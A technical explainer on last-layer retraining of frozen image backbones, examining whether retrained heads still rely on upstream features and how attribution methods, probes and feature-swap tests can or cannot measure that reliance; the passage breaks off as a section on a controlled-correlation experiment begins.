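# Does a model that retrains only its output layer keep relying on the pretrained features?

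## What stays fixed when only the output layer is retrained?

Last-layer retraining adapts a trained neural network to a new task by fitting a new output layer on labelled examples of that task while keeping every other layer frozen. Papers also call this linear probing or fixed-feature transfer. The frozen layers are the backbone, and the output layer is the head. The original training task is the upstream task, and the new one is the downstream task.

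Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, give the example of Alice, who trains a network to tell cats from dogs, and Bob, who retrains only its last layer to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones. Bob gets remarkable accuracy. If dogs appear more often outdoors and cats indoors, Alice may have solved most of Bob's problem without knowing it. It is then unclear whether Bob's predictions depend on things like sofas and sky, or still depend on the cats and dogs.

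Retraining only the output layer is common because it takes little compute. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) presents an image model built for this use, with a frozen backbone that needs only a single pass to provide features for many tasks. Freezing used to reduce accuracy considerably. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) compared training a new head on fixed features with full fine-tuning, which trains all the layers on the downstream task. Fine-tuning did better in 188 of 192 combinations of dataset and model. Siméoni and colleagues, however, report that DINOv3 with a frozen backbone outperformed specialised fine-tuned systems in object detection and image segmentation.

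### The head is a regression on fixed inputs

Write $x$ for an input, say an image, and $h(x) = (h_1(x), \dots, h_d(x))$ for the list of $d$ numbers that the backbone passes to the head. This list is the representation. For each class $c$ the head has a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and it computes a score

$$s_c(x) = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{cj}\, h_j(x) + b_c .$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and training adjusts only $w_c$ and $b_c$ to make the correct labels more probable. The vector $h(x)$ for a given image therefore does not change during training, and the procedure is an ordinary logistic regression whose inputs come from a neural network.

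When only the output layer is retrained, the pretrained features can stay literally fixed. *CanViT* (2026) runs five DINOv3 backbones over the images, stores one vector per image, and fits the heads on the stored vectors without running the backbones or loading an image again. Fitting the heads is also a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in an inferior local optimum. The backbone, the downstream examples and the training penalty therefore largely determine the result.

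Adding the same vector to every class's weights raises or lowers all the scores together and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, as Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Probe*. The training data therefore constrain only the differences between class scores, so statements about what a head "uses" are safest when they concern those differences rather than any single score.

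### Depending on the representation, relying on the input

In one sense, Bob's model still depends on what Alice's network learned, because every prediction passes through $h(x)$ and Alice's training shaped $h$. This is true by construction for any head and any task, so we learn nothing from it about the particular model Bob ends up with.

An input feature is a property of the input itself, such as which animal is in the picture or how much sky is visible. It differs from a coordinate of the representation, which may respond to several input features. Bob's model relies on an input feature to the extent that its output changes when someone alters that feature and holds the rest of the input fixed. For example, if replacing the dog with a cat in the same garden changes the "outdoor" score, the model relies on which animal is in the picture when it computes that score. Wang and Lu (2026), in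 *Inference Dynamics*, use a measure of this kind for image classifiers. They take the score of the predicted class on the original image and subtract its score on a matched image with one visual cue removed. A model can rely on a feature even if changing that feature leaves the predicted label the same.

It is easy to confuse reliance with something weaker. An input feature is decodable if some linear head could read it off the representation. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews a large literature that trains small classifiers, called probes, on a network's internal activations to find out what information they hold. The catch, in Belinkov's account, is that the probe and the original network come out of two separate training runs. A successful probe shows a correlation between the activations and the property, and leaves open whether the network's own predictions involve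 that property at all. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, make the same point about information left over from earlier processing that later layers never touch. (A failed probe settles less than one might hope, too, because the property may be present in a form too convoluted for that probe.)

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) shows the gap in an experiment on skin-cancer classifiers. The researchers pasted an artificial microscope-lens artifact into some of the images, then compared a clean model, trained without the artifact, with a model trained with it in 40% of the melanoma images. The early layers of both models encoded the artifact. The later layers of the clean model filtered it out, but in the other model it accounted for a large share of the variance all the way to the output. On data where the artifact and melanoma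 occurred together, a linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance in the clean model to the artifact, although that model could not have learned to use it. The researchers' own method, which splits each layer's variance jointly among the candidate features, put the figure below 1% in the last two layers.

Decodability is also easy to achieve, even in an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated inputs with two underlying factors and passed them through a network with random weights. At a width of about 100 units, a linear readout already recovered both factors almost perfectly. But in wide random networks, the two factors accounted for only about a fifth of the variance in the features.

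All this also applies to Bob, whose new head is a linear probe. In a probing study, the probe is a tool for studying the network underneath, but in last-layer retraining it is part of the final model. The decodability of Bob's own feature therefore limits how well he can do. The decodability of Alice's feature shows only that a head could use it, and whether Bob's head does depends on its weights.

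### What no head can recover

The backbone puts a hard limit on those weights, and the chain rule shows where it lies. Since the input enters the score only through $h$,

$$\nabla_x s_c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{cj}\, \nabla_x h_j(x).$$

For an image, each $\nabla_x h_j(x)$ is a map of how strongly coordinate $j$ responds to a small change in each pixel. The backbone determines these maps, and the head only sets the $d$ weights per class used to add them up, which are the same for every image. If no coordinate responds to a pixel, every term in the sum is zero there, whatever the weights. Attribution methods, which divide a model's score among the parts of its input, mostly have the same structure. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues note that, for a linear head, the attributions from integrated gradients and several other methods are a weighted sum of the attributions for the individual coordinates.

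The rule that gradients give for small changes also holds for large ones. Replacing $x$ with $x'$ changes the score by $w_c \cdot (h(x') - h(x))$. If the backbone maps both images to the same vector, every head gives them the same score, no matter how much downstream data is available. Exact collisions are presumably rare, but near-collisions are better documented. *CANDOR* (2026) cites work on "CLIP-blind pairs", images that one encoder maps close together and another keeps apart, but cautions that such pairs cannot test whether either encoder alone separates a given set of labels. A head can in principle magnify a small difference with a large weight, but this also magnifies anything else that varies along that direction, including noise.

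How much performance drops when the pretrained features are frozen varies with the task. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) reports a large drop in detecting kidney abnormalities. Logistic regression on the frozen features of a pretrained CT-scan encoder reached an AUC of at most 0.605, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while full fine-tuning reached 0.840. I would not attribute the whole gap to information missing from the frozen features.

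The researchers averaged each feature map over its whole volume before fitting the regression, which can obscure a small lesion. The figure for fine-tuning comes from a model that also received a full mask as input.

### A worked example

So at least one coordinate of $h$ must respond to Bob's feature, but this is not enough, because the coordinates that respond to it may also respond to Alice's.

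Let $a$ be the upstream feature and $b$ the downstream feature, two independent quantities with mean zero and variance one. The head's target is $b$ itself. Least squares stands in for logistic regression here, to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose first that the backbone has a single coordinate,

$$h = a + 0.5\,b .$$

Its variance is $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$ and its covariance with the target is $0.5$, so the best weight is $0.5/1.25 = 0.4$ and the model's output is

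$$0.4\,h = 0.4\,a + 0.2\,b .$$

The output has variance $0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20$, of which $0.16$ comes from $a$, so a feature irrelevant to the task accounts for 80% of the variance in the predictions. The mean squared error is $0.4^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.8$, and the model explains 20% of the target's variance ($R^2 = 0.2$).

The retrained output still depends on $a$ because the only coordinate carrying $b$ carries twice as much $a$. This is true even though the labels don't depend on $a$ and the fit is optimal, and more data would not change it. Any other nonzero weight, including one from a logistic fit, keeps the same four-to-one ratio of variances, and a weight of zero removes both $a$ and $b$. Mohamud and Brink's smallest model has the same structure, since Alice's backbone outputs one number and Bob can only rescale it. When the two tasks' features were uncorrelated, Alice's number contained only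 her own feature, and Bob did no better than chance.

Now give the backbone a second coordinate:

$$h_1 = a + 0.5\,b, \qquad h_2 = a - 0.5\,b .$$

Least squares gives the weights $(1, -1)$, so the output is $h_1 - h_2 = b$. The predictions no longer depend on $a$, and $R^2$ is 1. Although $a$ dominates both coordinates equally, the second one helps because it contains $a$ and $b$ in a different proportion. The head can therefore cancel $a$ by subtracting one coordinate from the other.

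With a second coordinate, the upstream feature $a$ becomes easier to decode, but the downstream model stops relying on it. The best linear readout of $a$ explains 80% of its variance with one coordinate and all of it with two, since $(h_1 + h_2)/2 = a$.

Amnesic probing, a test that Barez and colleagues describe, gives the same result. It fits a probe for a feature, deletes the probe's direction from the representation, and checks what happens to the output. In the two-coordinate case, the probe for $a$ points along $(1, 1)$, deleting that direction leaves $(0.5\,b, -0.5\,b)$, and the head still outputs $b$. In the one-coordinate case, the deletion removes the whole representation, including $b$. Barez and colleagues warn that erasing one feature can damage another in this way, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about reliance.

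The weights are a poor guide to how much the model relies on a feature. Given the weights $(1, -1)$ and the fact that each coordinate is 80% $a$, a reader might conclude that the model relies heavily on $a$, although the two $a$ terms cancel. Statisticians call a variable that gets its weight by cancelling part of another variable a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which one channel contains signal plus a disturbance and another contains only the disturbance. The best weights are again $(1, -1)$, even though the second channel contains no signal. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) makes the general point that the disturbance largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights.

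With more coordinates, write the representation as $h = a\,u + b\,v$, where the vectors $u$ and $v$ record how strongly each coordinate responds to the upstream feature $a$ and the downstream feature $b$. To drop $a$ and keep $b$, the head needs a weight vector $w$ with $w \cdot u = 0$ and $w \cdot v \neq 0$, which exists exactly when $v$ is not a multiple of $u$. If there are several upstream features to drop, $v$ must lie outside the span of their directions. In a real backbone, $u$ and $v$ also change from one input to the next while the head's weights stay fixed, so a cancellation that works on one image may be incomplete on another.

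Noise also makes the removal of $a$ incomplete. Keep $h_1 = a + 0.5\,b$, but let the second coordinate be $a + n$, where $n$ is independent noise with variance one. The vectors $u$ and $v$ still point in different directions, and weights of $(1, -1)$ would still remove $a$ entirely, but they would add all of $n$ to the output. Least squares gives weights of $(2/3, -1/3)$, so the output is $(a + b - n)/3$. The upstream feature accounts for a third of the output's variance, down from 80%, and $R^2$ rises only from 0.2 to 0.33.

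## How can attribution show which features the retrained model uses?

In the worked example, we had a formula for $h$, so we could use one line of algebra to find how much of the output came from $a$. We have no such formula for the dog or the sky in a real backbone. Attribution methods try to compensate by dividing the score for a single image among its pixels. If most of Bob's "outdoor" score is assigned to the dog's pixels, his model seems to rely on Alice's feature. That inference can be wrong for several reasons, and some popular methods would produce nearly the same map whatever Bob's head had learned.

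### Integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel, but it can miss features that matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though reducing $x$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

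Their own method, integrated gradients, collects gradients all the way from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. For a score $s$, pixel $i$ receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(s) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt .$$

The baseline represents the absence of signal and is usually an all-black picture for images. The method fades the image in from black, averages each pixel's gradient over the stages, and multiplies that average by the amount the pixel changed. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient is 1/2 and the change is 2, so $x$ gets an attribution of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 stages are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

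The attributions satisfy completeness, which means that they add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(s) = s(x) - s(x') .$$

Integrated gradients attributions are also linear, so if one function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a short list of such axioms. Later work found counterexamples, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. Completeness and linearity hold whether or not the original uniqueness argument does.

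### Two mixtures of the same maps

Linearity is especially useful when the head is linear. The constant $b_c$ has no gradient, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(s_c) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{cj}\, \mathrm{IG}_i(h_j) .$$

Each $\mathrm{IG}(h_j)$ is a map over the image that shows which pixels moved coordinate $j$ away from its baseline value. As with plain gradients, the backbone determines these maps and the head only combines them, so an upstream and a downstream map can differ only because the heads' weights differ.

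In the worked example, the inputs are $a$ and $b$ themselves, the baseline is $a = b = 0$, and the actual input is $a = b = 1$. With one coordinate, $h = a + 0.5\,b$, the coordinate's map assigns 1 to $a$ and 0.5 to $b$. The best weight is 0.4 for Bob's target and 0.8 for Alice's target, $a$. With two coordinates, the maps are $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$.

| Backbone | Head | Weights | Attribution to $a$ | Attribution to $b$ |
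|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | Upstream | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| One coordinate | Downstream | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Two coordinates | Upstream | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| Two coordinates | Downstream | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |

With a single coordinate, Alice's and Bob's maps can differ only in scale, so the usual normalisation makes them identical. Their maps have nothing in common when there are two coordinates, even though both heads combine the same two underlying maps.

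Attribution can also divide the score among the representation's coordinates instead of the pixels. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) extends integrated gradients to an intermediate layer by following the curve that the layer's activations trace as the input moves from the baseline $x'$ to the image $x$. For a linear head, the shape of the curve doesn't matter, and coordinate $j$ receives $w_{cj}\,(h_j(x) - h_j(x'))$. These attributions can be as misleading as the weights. At $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, Bob's two coordinates receive $3.5$ and $-2.5$, mostly from the $a$ terms that cancel in his output.

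Attribution to pixels can mislead in the same way. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model corrects for age, and age then receives attribution even though age alone does not predict the disease. Integrated gradients, plain gradients, SHAP and LIME all give importance to such suppressor variables. They suggest that lighting or weather could be suppressor variables in photographs. Attribution on the dog may therefore mean only that Bob's head uses those pixels to correct the information it gets from other pixels.

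### From a map to a share of the score

Nobody wants to know about pixel 4,071. To measure a whole region $R$, such as the pixels showing the dog, add up its attributions:

$$A_R = \sum_{i \in R} \mathrm{IG}_i(s) .$$

If the regions together cover the image, completeness makes their sums add up to $s(x) - s(x')$, so dividing $A_R$ by that total gives the region's share of the score. A negative share means the region lowered the score. Sundararajan and colleagues calculate similar shares for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%.

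If attributions are averaged over each region instead of summed, the regions' values no longer add up to the total attribution. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* makes this point about Shapley values, which also have a completeness property. Suppose a dog covers 2,000 pixels with a total attribution of 3, and the sky covers 8,000 pixels with a total of 4. The averages are 0.0015 and 0.0005, so the dog looks three times as important although the sky contributed more. Averaging doesn't distort the comparison when the regions are the same size, like the left and right halves that Mohamud and Brink compare in their two-digit images.

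Positive and negative attributions can also cancel, either within a region or across images. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found negative attributions inside the lesions and positive ones around their edges, so a sum over a lesion understates how strongly the network responds to it. Across images, Bob's output in the one-coordinate example gives $a$ an attribution of $0.4\,a$, which averages to about zero over many inputs because $a$ has mean zero, even though $a$ accounts for 80% of the variance in his predictions.

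Summing the signed attributions within each region of each image, then averaging the absolute values of those sums, avoids cancellation across images. If $a$ and $b$ follow the same distribution, this gives $a$ a share of two thirds in the one-coordinate case. Averaging the squares instead gives 80%, the same as the share of variance. Either is defensible, but readers need to know which one a paper reports. Taking the absolute value at each pixel before summing is more drastic, because noise at any pixel then counts as evidence of reliance. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which tests whether attribution methods find known triggers planted in images, reports that gradient-based methods consistently need absolute values and that methods which integrate along a path need them less.

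### One classifier, many maps

All of this depends on the class score $s_c$ being the right quantity to attribute, which it often isn't for a head trained with softmax and cross-entropy loss. Gairola and colleagues studied Bob's situation, a frozen backbone with a new head, and found that how the head was trained affected the attributions more than how the backbone was pretrained.

Their backbones included networks trained on labelled images, networks trained on unlabelled images with MoCov2, BYOL or DINO, and CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. Most were ResNet-50 convolutional networks, and some were vision transformers. The researchers froze each backbone, trained new heads on it, and applied a wide range of attribution methods, including integrated gradients, LIME, GradCAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a relevance score backwards from layer to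 layer. They also tested B-cos networks, whose architecture provides its own attribution maps.

Their main measure was a pointing game. They arranged several images of different classes in a grid, computed the attribution map for one class, and recorded what fraction of the positive attribution fell in that class's cell. For photographs with labelled objects, they used the object's bounding box instead. They also deleted the least important pixels first to see how long the prediction held, and measured how concentrated each map was.

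The trouble starts with the freedom noted earlier: adding one vector $\Delta$ to every class's weights leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Each score on image $x$ shifts by the same $\delta = \Delta \cdot h(x)$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_c + \delta}}{\sum_k e^{s_k + \delta}} = \frac{e^{\delta} e^{s_c}}{e^{\delta}\sum_k e^{s_k}} = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}} .$$

However, the map for class $c$ gains the extra term $\sum_j \Delta_j\, \mathrm{IG}_i(h_j)$. Since $\Delta$ can take any value, this term can be any linear combination of the coordinate maps.

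In the two-coordinate example, attribution can give most of the credit to a feature that has no effect on the probabilities. If the class "outdoor" has weights $(0.5, -0.5)$ and "indoor" has weights $(-0.5, 0.5)$, their scores are $b/2$ and $-b/2$, which don't depend on $a$. Adding $(5, 5)$ to both weight vectors changes the scores to $10a + b/2$ and $10a - b/2$, because $h_1 + h_2 = 2a$. At $a = b = 1$, the "outdoor" map then gives 10 to Alice's feature and 0.5 to Bob's, but the probabilities are unchanged for every input and still depend only on $b$.

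Gairola and colleagues built such a pair of heads on a real backbone. The heads have identical predictions and losses, but on the same image grid, LRP maps for the class "bighorn" put 65.7% of the positive attribution in the correct cell for one head and 11.9% for the other.

Their remedy is to train the head with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. A shift common to all classes then changes the loss, and training penalises a head that raises the scores of the wrong classes. Localisation in the grid game improved for every type of pretraining in this comparison:

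| Pretraining | LRP, cross-entropy | LRP, binary cross-entropy | B-cos, cross-entropy | B-cos, binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19% | 51% | – | – |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% | 48% | 81% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% | 43% | 71% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% | 43% | 80% |

Localisation also improved for vision transformers, by 0.4 to 15.7 percentage points depending on the backbone and the attribution method, and the accuracy of their heads changed by little more than a point at most. GradCAM and the product of input and gradient improved consistently only on B-cos networks. Replacing the linear head with a small three-layer B-cos network helped further. For DINO with integrated gradients, localisation rose from 70% to 89% and accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%. But ordinary multilayer heads made localisation on the image grids worse.

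Gairola and colleagues hypothesize that the common shift causes the poor maps of cross-entropy heads, but it may be only part of the cause. The cross-entropy gradient for class $k$ is $(p_k - t_k)\,h(x)$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of the class weight vectors unchanged, and weight decay shrinks it. A head that starts near zero therefore ends up with a common component too small to ruin a map in the way the constructed pair does. Training with binary cross-entropy also produces a different head, which may actually use different features.

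That matters for Bob if he wants to know what his existing cross-entropy model relies on, because retraining it with another loss would give him a different model to explain. A high localisation score is not quite what he needs either. The score is higher when maps fall on the labelled object, but if his model relies on the background, an accurate map should highlight the background.

Attributing a difference between two class scores avoids both problems without changing the model. The map for $s_c - s_k$ combines the coordinate maps using the weights $w_c - w_k$, so any vector $\Delta$ added to every class's weights cancels. In the example, "outdoor" minus "indoor" is $b$ before and after the shift. With many classes, subtracting the average score of all the classes from $s_c$ also cancels $\Delta$, and it doesn't require choosing a second class for comparison.

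Attributing the softmax probability also removes the shift. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive its gradient, which one can write as

$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla s_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla s_k\Big) .$$

The bracket is again a difference between scores, but the whole expression shrinks towards zero when the model is very confident. The expression's weights also change as the image fades in, so the map is no longer a fixed mixture of coordinate maps. Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities for integrated gradients and raw scores for methods like GradCAM that suffer from vanishing gradients. In the backdoor benchmark, however, integration-based methods did better on raw scores. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a benchmark of ordinary networks may not contain large shifts shared by all class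 scores, though someone who wants to mislead can easily create one. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) adds to every class score a term that depends on one corner of the last pooling layer. The predictions stay the same, but heatmaps based on raw scores become badly distorted.

### Methods that barely respond to the head

Alice's and Bob's models differ only in the last layer, so an attribution method that doesn't use that layer gives the same result for both. Some methods don't use it, and this is easy to test for.

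Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced practically the same maps after the weights were randomised, as did its combination with GradCAM. An edge detector, which uses no model, produces very similar images.

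The integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had random weights, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled. The rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers became random, but stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports a rank correlation near zero when only the last layer is random.

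The bird is visible in the map because every attribution contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which makes the image show through whatever the gradients are. For a white digit on a black background, with a black baseline, every background pixel gets exactly zero, and only the strokes can get nonzero attributions. Similar maps of such an image therefore aren't evidence that Alice's and Bob's models rely on the same features. A fair comparison keeps the signs of the attributions and includes maps from a few random heads on the same backbone, to show how similar the maps are when the head hasn't been trained.

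Methods with modified backpropagation have a more basic defect. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, examined several that replace the gradient with a relevance score of their own. One common rule passes back only positive relevance, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. The product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $C = c\,\gamma^{\mathsf T}$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors for the given image. If Alice's head sends the relevance vector $v$ down through the backbone and Bob's head sends $w$, the two maps are

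$$C v = (\gamma \cdot v)\,c \qquad\text{and}\qquad C w = (\gamma \cdot w)\,c .$$

Both are multiples of the same vector $c$. After normalisation they are the same map, apart perhaps from a flipped sign.

Sixt and colleagues checked this on 200 images per network by comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a random one. On an image similarity scale where 1 means identical, the affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For a picture of a cat and a dog, one form of LRP gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution and guided backpropagation are also affected. DeepLIFT is not, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and neither are methods that use the true gradient, including integrated gradients. Some researchers have proposed subtracting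 two normalised maps, which makes the class differences visible but doesn't remove the underlying convergence.

An affected method would attribute the predictions of Bob's model to the same pixels as those of Alice's, regardless of what his output layer computed. Anyone who trusted the maps would conclude that Bob's model still relies on Alice's features.

Whether a method passes such tests also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures with two objects, a digit and a shape, and trains one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, each highlighting the object that decided the label. ImageNet photographs mostly contain one object, so the object a map should highlight hardly changes from model to model, and an insensitive method can go unnoticed. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors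 in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a more charitable reading of the modified backpropagation methods, arguing that their maps represent the input information involved in a decision, not how much each input matters. Even on that reading, they are the wrong tool for comparing how much two heads rely on a feature.

### What the map leaves open

Even if a method responds to the head, its attributions are relative to a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero and no visible signal. Both a black image and an image of pure noise meet these criteria. With a black baseline, a dark dog gets little attribution because its pixels are already close to black. If the model recognises a digit partly by an empty black space in the middle, that space gets no attribution because it matches the baseline.

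Another problem is that attribution methods can disagree when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$, with a baseline of zero. On the straight path from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$. Yet setting $x_2$ to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Shapley values average each feature's effect over every order of switching the features on, and they attribute half the output to each feature. The researchers concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

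Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalized examples like this. Their result covers every method that satisfies completeness and a weak form of linearity, which requires that a feature entering the model through its own separate term get the attribution of that term alone. Suppose someone sees only a feature's attribution and must decide between two hypotheses about the model near $x$, for example that the output responds to small changes in the feature or that it doesn't. If the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions, and the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question, no decision rule can guarantee better results than random guessing.

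With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(x) - f(x')$. This depends only on the function's values at $x$ and $x'$, so it doesn't determine whether $f$ is rising, falling or flat at $x$. The proof for many features works similarly, by changing the model far from $x$ until the attribution takes any chosen value.

This is a worst case over models, and attribution might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested that on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether its attribution predicted how the output changed. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Single pixels are a harsh test, though, and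 the experiments don't show that the total attribution over a whole dog or digit is equally uninformative. Linear models don't have this problem, so the mixing weights in Bob's linear head are not in doubt, but the coordinate maps he mixes come from a deep network and are fully subject to it.

Equally good models may also have different attributions. *Signal or noise?* trained networks on heart recordings from different random starting points. All were accurate, but the average correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. Bob avoids most of this variation if he only refits his head on a fixed backbone, because his fitting problem is convex, but a different training run by Alice would bring it back. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for correlated features. If two models of nearly equal accuracy rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no single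 ranking that orders both features can be faithful to both models. Cats and dogs are correlated with gardens and sofas, so one good downstream model may rely on the animal and another on the background.

### Changing the feature itself

The definition of reliance suggests a more direct test. Take an image, replace one input feature, keep the other features as they were, and run the model again. For two classes $c$ and $k$, the change in the score difference is

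$$D = (w_c - w_k) \cdot \big(h(x_{\text{swapped}}) - h(x)\big) .$$

This takes little compute because the frozen backbone has to process each pair of images only once. We can then use the stored difference $h(x_{\text{swapped}}) - h(x)$ to test Alice's head, Bob's head and any number of random heads.

In the one-coordinate example, changing $a$ from 1 to −1 changes Bob's output by 0.8, and the same change in $b$ changes it by 0.4. With two coordinates, the changes are 0 for $a$ and 2 for $b$. Replacing each feature's value with values drawn at random from other inputs and averaging the squared changes in output gives 0.32 for $a$ and 0.08 for $b$ in the one-coordinate model. The share for $a$ is therefore 80%, the same as its share of the variance. This test doesn't require coordinate weights, gradients or a black baseline, and a shift common to all classes cancels out.

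A swap can also identify the feature, while a map shows only its location. *Signal or noise?* makes this point about heart recordings. A highlighted T-wave, one of the bumps in the recording of each heartbeat, might matter for its height, shape or timing, and the heatmap doesn't show which. An experimenter can test the height by changing it while keeping the timing fixed. Similarly, a map that highlights a dog doesn't show Bob whether his model responds to the animal's species or to the green light that grass reflects onto its fur.

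Integrated gradients can use the swapped image from the swap test as the baseline $x'$. Completeness then guarantees that the attributions add up to the difference in score between the two images, and pixels that the swap left unchanged get zero. The map shows where within the changed region the measured effect came from. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which concerns small changes near $x$ rather than a comparison with the baseline.

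"Keeping the rest fixed" can mean two things. Haufe and colleagues give the example $X_1 = Y - X_2$, where $Y$ is the target and the best model computes $X_1 + X_2$. If someone overwrites only the second input, the output changes. If someone changes $X_2$ at its source, $X_1$ changes with it and the output stays at $Y$. The second kind of change is the relevant one for Bob. An experiment that swaps the animal should also change its shadow and reflection, and should hold the garden fixed rather than every pixel outside the animal's outline.

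A model might ignore one swap but respond to another, so a single swap can miss a dependence. Bilodeau and colleagues propose sampling many values of the feature and reporting reliance if any of them moves the output by more than a set threshold. This never reports reliance where there is none, and the chance of missing a real dependence falls as the number of samples grows. But they need roughly 20,000 model evaluations to detect, more than 90% of the time, whether a 5% change in ten watermark pixels can move the output by more than 1%. That figure already assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. Trying a few plausible swaps per image takes far fewer evaluations but doesn't guarantee any such detection rate.

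The most serious weakness is that the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data. Covering the dog with a grey rectangle also adds a new object to the image, and the score may drop simply because the network has never processed such an image. Sundararajan and colleagues gave this as a reason to distrust tests that scramble the most important pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces the same failure in occlusion, SHAP and LIME to a choice of perturbation that papers often leave unstated. One established response, described by Sixt and colleagues, is to retrain the network on images with the pixels removed, so that the gaps become familiar. But this measures how useful the remaining pixels are to a new model, while Bob wants to know about his existing model.

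Replacing part of an image with a natural alternative is usually better than deleting it. This is easy with two-digit images, since any left digit can sit next to any right digit without a visible seam. Photographs are harder, because a cat pasted over a dog leaves edges, and generated replacements may slightly alter the background. If the upstream and downstream labels always agree in training, even a seamless swap that breaks the agreement creates a combination absent from the training data. The measured change then reflects both the model's reliance on the feature and its response to an unfamiliar image.

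## What happens to reliance when the correlation between the two tasks is controlled?

Mohamud and Brink's main experiment uses two-digit images. They set how often the two digits agree, which controls how closely Alice's task and Bob's are related. Before this experiment, they studied a linear model with only a few parameters.

### One number to pass on

The input is a list of $2k$ normally distributed numbers with mean zero. Alice's label depends on the first $k$ of them and Bob's on the last $k$:

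$$p(y^{\text{Alice}} = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(x_1 + \dots + x_k), \qquad p(y^{\text{Bob}} = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(x_{k+1} + \dots + x_{2k}),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a number into a probability. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the correlation between Alice's features and Bob's. With $k = 1$, $x_1$ might represent cat or dog, and $x_2$ indoors or outdoors.

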